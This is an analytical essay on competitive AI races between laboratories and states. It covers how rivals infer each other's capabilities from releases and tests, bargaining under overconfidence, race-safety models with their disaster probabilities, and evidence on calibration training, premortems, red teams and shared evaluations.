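AI rivals can learn about each other from model releases, independent tests and deployment. A release shows what a laboratory can do and is willing to publish. An independent test is harder to manipulate, but usually covers only a few skills. Sales of a deployed system partly reflect how useful customers find it, but also depend on prices, marketing and trade restrictions. None of these sources reveals much about models that a laboratory keeps private.

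Each result is also a noisy sign of who will win. Suppose the stronger laboratory has the best public model only 60% of the time. If two laboratories start with the same beliefs as A and B in the table, one of them has to get six results ahead before they can settle. That takes about 25 independent comparisons on average, or just over four years if there is one every two months. It would probably take longer in practice, because comparisons a few months apart often involve closely related models and so aren't independent.

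Rivals can learn faster from a surprising result, such as DeepSeek's R1, than from another modest improvement, but only if they accept the result. The loser can dismiss a genuine result by saying that the winner tuned its model to popular tests. This excuse is convenient because such suspicions, like Clark's about Kimi K3, may be correct.

Suppose A in the original example thinks that B is gaming the tests, and treats each result for B as only 1.2 times as likely if B is stronger than if A is, while B still treats it as twice as likely. After four results for B, A still gives itself an 81% chance of winning and demands 53% of the prize, while B demands 79%. The total is 132%, slightly more than before the first result. They could settle only after 13 results in a row for B.

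B might be the one making the mistake, if it has trained its models on the test questions and forgotten how much this raises their scores. Either way, the same public evidence can make the rivals disagree more about who is likely to win before it makes them disagree less. A laboratory that blames its defeats on unfair tests and credits its victories to talent may stay optimistic for a long time.

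### When the decisive result comes too late

A battle can help two sides settle because it usually leaves both with something to bargain over. Slantchev notes that few wars end with the complete defeat of one side. But in a race for a decisive advantage, the rivals may learn the most about who is stronger when one of them wins, and by then the winner has no need to offer the loser anything.

Early results help correct the rivals' optimism only if they predict who will finish first. A laboratory could lose most of the early comparisons and still win by being first to build AI that could rapidly improve itself. If Asia Society is right that AI has no finish line, this problem is less serious, because the rivals will keep getting results and will always have something left to divide.

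Even if the race has no decisive finish, rivals may correct their beliefs only after racing has done most of the damage that gave them their main reason to settle. In the example with A and B, the fourth result makes a deal possible because a race would still destroy a fifth of the prize. If the race has already done that damage by then, the two sides' demands will add up to 112% of what is left. They would need nine results in a row to reach a deal, and by that point A would settle for almost nothing.

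### When better information leads to conflict

Rivals who get accurate information in time may still fight. Fey and Ramsay show that if two countries are both optimistic, giving one of them full information leads to war, even if they would otherwise have stayed at peace.

In one of their examples, each country has a new weapon, a defence against it, or neither. A country with the weapon has a 90% chance of beating one with neither, but only a 30% chance against one with the defence. All other contests are even. A settlement gives each side half the prize, and we can suppose that war leaves each side worse off by 5% of the prize's value. When neither country knows what the other has, only those with the weapon attack. A country with the defence would like to fight a rival that has the weapon, but it can wait for that rival to attack.

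Suppose one country finds out what the other has. If it has the weapon and sees that its rival has the defence, it won't attack. A rival with the defence can therefore no longer count on being attacked, so it attacks first, without knowing what the other country has. Two countries that both have the defence will then go to war, even though their chances are even and they would have stayed at peace if neither had known what the other had.

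### How knowing the gap affects safety

Information can also make a race more dangerous by changing how careful the rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; later journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

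A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. With maximum enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of a disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
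|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Racing is safest when teams can't tell whether they are weak or strong, because they then don't know whether cutting corners will help them. But teams can't easily avoid learning about their own abilities, so the more practical question is whether they should learn about each other's.

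If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks. A weak team can win only if its rival is weak too, which becomes unlikely when capabilities vary widely. If both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races. The leader sets its safety at its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because with any more safety the other team would gain by lowering its own safety to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

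Sharing information therefore raises the risk when enmity is high or capabilities vary widely, and can lower it when both enmity and the variation in capabilities are lower. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, more competitors make the race riskier. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a higher score only raises the chance of winning. They call the strength of this effect "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning if decisiveness is 10, and a 62% chance if it is 5. The next table shows what their model implies for two states that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.9.

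| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster with decisiveness of 5 | Chance of disaster with decisiveness of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win, and the laggard has little hope of catching up. If they learn that they are level, they cut corners, especially when a small lead is likely to decide the race. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public reduced the overall risk when decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead decides the race, was below 6 and increased it above 6.

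Openness may be most useful early on, when nobody knows which research will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible, and the race intensified. If AI developers come to believe that more computing power will reliably produce better models, they may likewise see small leads as more decisive, whether or not they are right.

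Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk if enmity is high and lowers it if enmity is low. In their own model, the race is also more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster, because each side then benefits less from its own caution. That version seems to describe AI better than a race in which only the winner tests anything.

Their historical cases give some support to the idea that good information can start a race. The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower did not treat America's own as urgent. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 corrected that misjudgment and intensified the race. The United States sped up its programme, failed with a launch in December and put a satellite into orbit in January.

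The missile race is a weaker example of how openness can prevent a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might have built fewer missiles if the Soviet Union had been open about how few it had, but the American build-up continued after the missile gap turned out to be false. The researchers chose these cases to match the model's predictions, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

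The safety models assume that rivals reason correctly from the information they have. Overconfident rivals could react more sharply than these when they learn the truth. Suppose two states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model are level, but each believes it is ahead by 1. With a decisiveness of 10 and an enmity of 0.9, each will take almost every precaution. If they discover that they are level, each will cut its safety to 22%. But the discovery would also make each state demand a much smaller share of the prize, so correcting their optimism is safest when an enforceable deal is already on offer.

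## Correcting judgments about who leads

A government or laboratory can check whether it is too optimistic about winning before it decides whether to race, and psychologists have tested several ways of doing so. Most of these methods reduce overprecision, the error of being too certain. There is less evidence that they stop people from overrating their own side.

### Training people to be less certain

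Friedman tested the simplest remedy, a warning, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Before officials began his surveys, he showed a randomly chosen subset how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes reading this. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who saw no warning.

This improvement of about 6% closed two-fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' score and 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. The trained officials still did worse than that on average. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution, so the officials mostly moved their answers towards 50% and didn't get much better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman couldn't test whether the effect lasted.

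Better evidence of a lasting effect comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran its forecasting tournament for several years. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on questions such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. They randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to get an hour of training or none. The training included a warning about overconfidence and a practice test with feedback.

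| Group | Average confidence | How often they were right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training at least halved overconfidence, and the benefit lasted through forecasting years of about nine months. In each of the project's four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters'. Friedman's two-minute warning did about as well as the project's training in its weakest year, but his officials were far more overconfident to begin with.

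Even the untrained volunteers were much better calibrated than Friedman's officials. The project scored every forecast and ranked the forecasters, which may have helped more than the training did. But it had no unscored group for comparison, and it attracted people who enjoyed forecasting enough to spend several hours a week on it. Forecasters who returned after a year of being scored were also not significantly more accurate than new ones.

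The volunteers were slightly too sure of their forecasts, but they rated themselves as less expert than the other forecasters on average. Neither experiment tested whether training improves how people compare themselves with others, which is the judgment that matters most in a race.

Training can also worsen underconfidence. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course with repeated feedback. The analysts answered questions about the populations of cities. After the course, they were less overconfident when giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer, but more underconfident when judging whether statements were true or false.

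Averaged over both tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21 percentage points to 1. The final gap was that small only because the overconfidence that remained on one task offset underconfidence on the other. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't improve more on the other. The study had no control group. It also provides little evidence about whether the improvement lasts, because most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course.

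The two tasks resemble estimating how many months ahead an AI laboratory is, which calls for a range, and judging whether it is ahead, which calls for a yes or no. The same adviser could need to become less confident in the estimate and more confident in the judgment.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

An organisation can also make people look for evidence they would otherwise miss, for example by asking how often similar efforts succeeded in the past. The Good Judgment Project's training taught this method, and in the fourth year trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used. Their forecasts based on past cases were more accurate. But the forecasters chose when to use the method, so they may have used it mainly where good comparisons were available.

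There are few good comparisons for an AI race. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but the United States landed the first people on the Moon. Whether the early leader won the space race depends on which achievement counts as winning.

Another method is to consider the opposite. In 1980, Asher Koriat and his colleagues found that people became better calibrated when they wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down a reason it might be right. Kelly and Mandel's analysts learned a version of this technique, but the course combined it with so much else that its own effect is unknown. Kelly and Mandel also note that methods that ask people for alternatives to their best guess have received little support.

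Advisers can also give a probability for every possible outcome. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters had to do this, and their probabilities had to add up to 100%. Friedman recommends that intelligence agencies do something similar. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that the analysts might have done better by weighing both explanations together. A minister who wants to know his country's chance of winning an AI race could also ask for the rival's chance and the chance that nobody gains a decisive lead, and check that the three add up to 100%.

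In a premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a leader tells the team to imagine that its plan has failed badly, and each person writes down why. This lets people mention problems they would normally keep quiet about. In one of Klein's examples, a previously quiet member of a military software project pointed out that the programs wouldn't run properly on laptops in the field.

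In *The premortem*, Collins calls the research on premortems thin. He describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a swine flu response plan. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its drawbacks, but they also regained the most once they had thought of solutions. In a 2016 study of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, teams that used premortems found more risks that experts considered original and plausible than teams that brainstormed did.

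*Improving Planning* describes a field experiment with 52 army cadets. Teams broke fewer rules in timed exercises when they used a premortem, and they took no longer. In a second experiment, with 72 people, a premortem did not produce significantly more reasons and solutions than imagining the worst case did.

A premortem can lower confidence without making people act differently. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they were more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck, and they did no more to improve their results. A laboratory that imagined losing an AI race might blame spies or chip shortages and ask for more protection,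 without checking whether its models were the best.

An organisation can also appoint a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan or argue the opponent's case. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases. In an American war game in 2002, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, led the opposing force and sank much of the American fleet. His team had exposed a weakness, but the organisers refloated the ships, restricted what he could do and continued the exercise. Red teams can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet power. Several of them were known for their hawkish views, and they moved the CIA's estimate further from the truth. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and it had fewer than half that number.

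Independent measurement has a better record than training. Satellite photographs cut the American estimate of Soviet missiles by about nine-tenths in 1961. CAISI's tests put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind American models, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied a two-month gap. Neither case was a controlled experiment, but both corrections were far larger than any the training achieved, and they concerned who was ahead, which the training didn't address.

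### Correcting the estimate without changing the adviser

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for organisations, describes the goal as making good decisions despite bias, rather than eliminating it. A government could therefore use an overconfident adviser's track record to adjust her estimates, without trying to correct her overconfidence.

Suppose a forecaster says the government has an 80% chance of winning a race, but only 60% of her past claims at 80% came true. A government with square-root utility prefers half the prize to racing if its chance of winning is below about 71%, so correcting her estimate to 60% would lead it to accept half. A risk-neutral government would still race.

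The choice depends on whose record the government uses. Friedman reports the figures for his officials and for the Good Judgment Project's volunteers.

| Record used to correct an estimate of 80% | Corrected chance of winning | Smallest share the government would accept | Response to an offer of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 64% | Refuse |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 75% | 56% | Refuse |
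| The adviser in the example | 60% | 36% | Accept |
| Friedman's officials | 55% | 30% | Accept |

Only a long record can justify a correction this large. If the adviser has made only ten claims at 80% and six came true, she may still be well calibrated, because someone whose 80% claims are right 80% of the time would get six or fewer right out of ten about 12% of the time. A reviewer would need about 35 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting that her true rate is 60%, using the usual 5% limit for false alarms.

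With a shorter record, the government should correct her estimate only part of the way. Suppose it initially trusts her as much as if it had seen eight of her ten previous 80% claims come true. If three of her next five come true, it should lower her 80% to 73% and still refuse half the prize. If six of her next ten come true, it should lower her 80% to 70%, which is just low enough for it to accept half the prize.

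No AI programme has a record of 35 races for decisive advantage. A programme could instead use its forecasts about smaller contests, such as which laboratory will have the best public model on a given date. At one contest every two months, collecting 35 would take nearly six years, and successive contests would often involve related models. Including forecasts about deadlines and sales would build a record faster, but Kelly and Mandel's results suggest that someone's errors on one kind of question are a poor guide to their errors on another.

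An adviser who knows that the government marks down her estimates may also start to exaggerate. Scoring her forecasts discourages this. If she believes the chance is 60% but says 80%, her expected Brier score is 0.28, compared with 0.24 if she is honest (lower is better). That small penalty may not matter to her if promising victory gets her a bigger budget.

### Questions to answer before measuring a lead

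An assessor can't score a claim as vague as "we lead in AI". Before seeing any results, the assessor should decide what the laboratory is claiming to lead in, who will measure the lead, over what period, and what result would show the claim is false. The table shows how a laboratory might make its claim testable.

| Question | Claim that is hard to test | Claim that could turn out to be false |
|---|---|---|
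| Lead in what? | AI in general | Share of tasks completed on a fixed set of programming and science problems |
| Measured by whom? | The laboratory | An outside tester that chooses the problems beforehand and gives every model the same tools |
| Over what period? | At the moment | On the last day of each quarter of 2027 |
| What would show the claim to be false? | Nothing specified | The laboratory leads on no more than one of the four dates |

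Settling these questions in advance prevents cherry-picking, but it doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict. Suppose the laboratory says it has an 80% chance of leading on each date, and the results are independent. If the 80% figure is correct, the laboratory will fail the test only about 3% of the time. But if it is evenly matched with its rival, it will still usually pass, failing 31% of the time. If the test instead used 12 independent comparisons and the laboratory failed by leading on six or fewer, an evenly matched laboratory would fail 61% of the time.

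The assessor should also decide how the results will change the laboratory's estimate of its chance of winning. A laboratory could pass this test and still be wrong to refuse half the prize, because a lead in 2027 raises its chance of winning much less if the race will last another nine years.

### Tests that both sides accept

Independent tests can settle a disagreement only if both rivals trust them. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these tournaments as contests on equal terms that reveal who makes more accurate estimates about which topics. In one tournament, an American intelligence research agency set the questions and scored five university-based teams by the same rule. The Good Judgment Project won, and was so far ahead after two years that the agency stopped funding the other four teams.

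AI rivals could hold a similar tournament about themselves. Suppose two laboratories each say they have an 80% chance of having the better model on an agreed date. Whichever is right gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the other gets 0.64. Because they can't both be right, their average will be 0.34 whoever wins, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get if each said 50%. A series of such forecasts would show which laboratory was more overconfident well before the main race ended.

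The United States and China do not appear to have a jointly accepted test of this kind. China would probably accept one only if Chinese experts helped choose the questions. Keeping the questions secret would stop laboratories from training on them, but neither side would want to trust questions that only the other had seen. Each side could write half the questions and keep them sealed until the test. If each side then did better on its own questions, both would at least learn how much the apparent lead depended on who had written them.

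In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outside evaluators, which brings companies closer to having evaluators whom rivals could trust. In early October the promises were still too recent to have a track record, and their purpose was to help slow AI development, not to rank laboratories. But evaluators with access to both companies' unreleased models could correct the error a company makes when it compares its own secret model with a rival's public one. They could tell each company whether the unreleased models were roughly level without revealing how either worked.

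This would require the companies' permission, and they can withdraw access. Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests in August was probably sensible, but it left outsiders with less information. Even independent estimates can be ambiguous. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied widely.

### Why rivals may not want to be corrected

Confidence helps a laboratory to recruit engineers, raise money and bargain, and may improve its chance of winning. Suppose a risk-averse laboratory has a 40% chance if its staff and investors know the truth, and a 50% chance if everyone believes the figure is 80%. The false belief raises the actual value of racing from the equivalent of a guaranteed 16% of the prize to the equivalent of a guaranteed 25%. But if the rival offers half the prize, the false belief leads the laboratory to refuse, so it would do better with the truth.

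Leaders could try to sound confident in public while keeping accurate estimates in private, but private doubts can leak. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who ran premortems on government strategy, warn that the results, or just the fact that officials held one, may reach the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy. They also warn that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This protects candour but makes it impossible to check later who was right. According to Friedman, American intelligence agencies have also traditionally resisted collecting data on their accuracy, because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

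A rival may also fear that it will lose out if it alone corrects its beliefs. Suppose two evenly matched rivals, A and B, have square-root utility and each think they have an 80% chance of winning. Each demands at least 64% of the prize to give up the race, so they can't agree on a split and they race. If A learns that its chance is really 50% and B doesn't, A will accept as little as 25%, but B still demands 64%. A deal is now possible, but A can get at most 36%.

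A's fear is therefore partly justified, because B gets the larger share by being overconfident. But A is still better off than in a race, since 36% of the prize gives it a utility of 0.60, compared with an expected utility of 0.50 from racing. If both corrected their beliefs, they could split the prize equally, and A's utility would be 0.71. A should want to correct its own beliefs even if B won't correct its beliefs, but A has good reason to hide from B how little it would accept.

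Accurate estimates can also favour racing. A laboratory whose true chance of winning is 80% should refuse half the prize, and one that distrusts every deal may race even when its chance is much lower. Better information about how close the rivals are can make them take more risks. Calibration can raise an estimate too. If an adviser gives a 65% chance of winning, but events she previously rated at 65% happened 75% of the time, a government that corrects her estimate to 75% will turn down an even split that it would otherwise have accepted.
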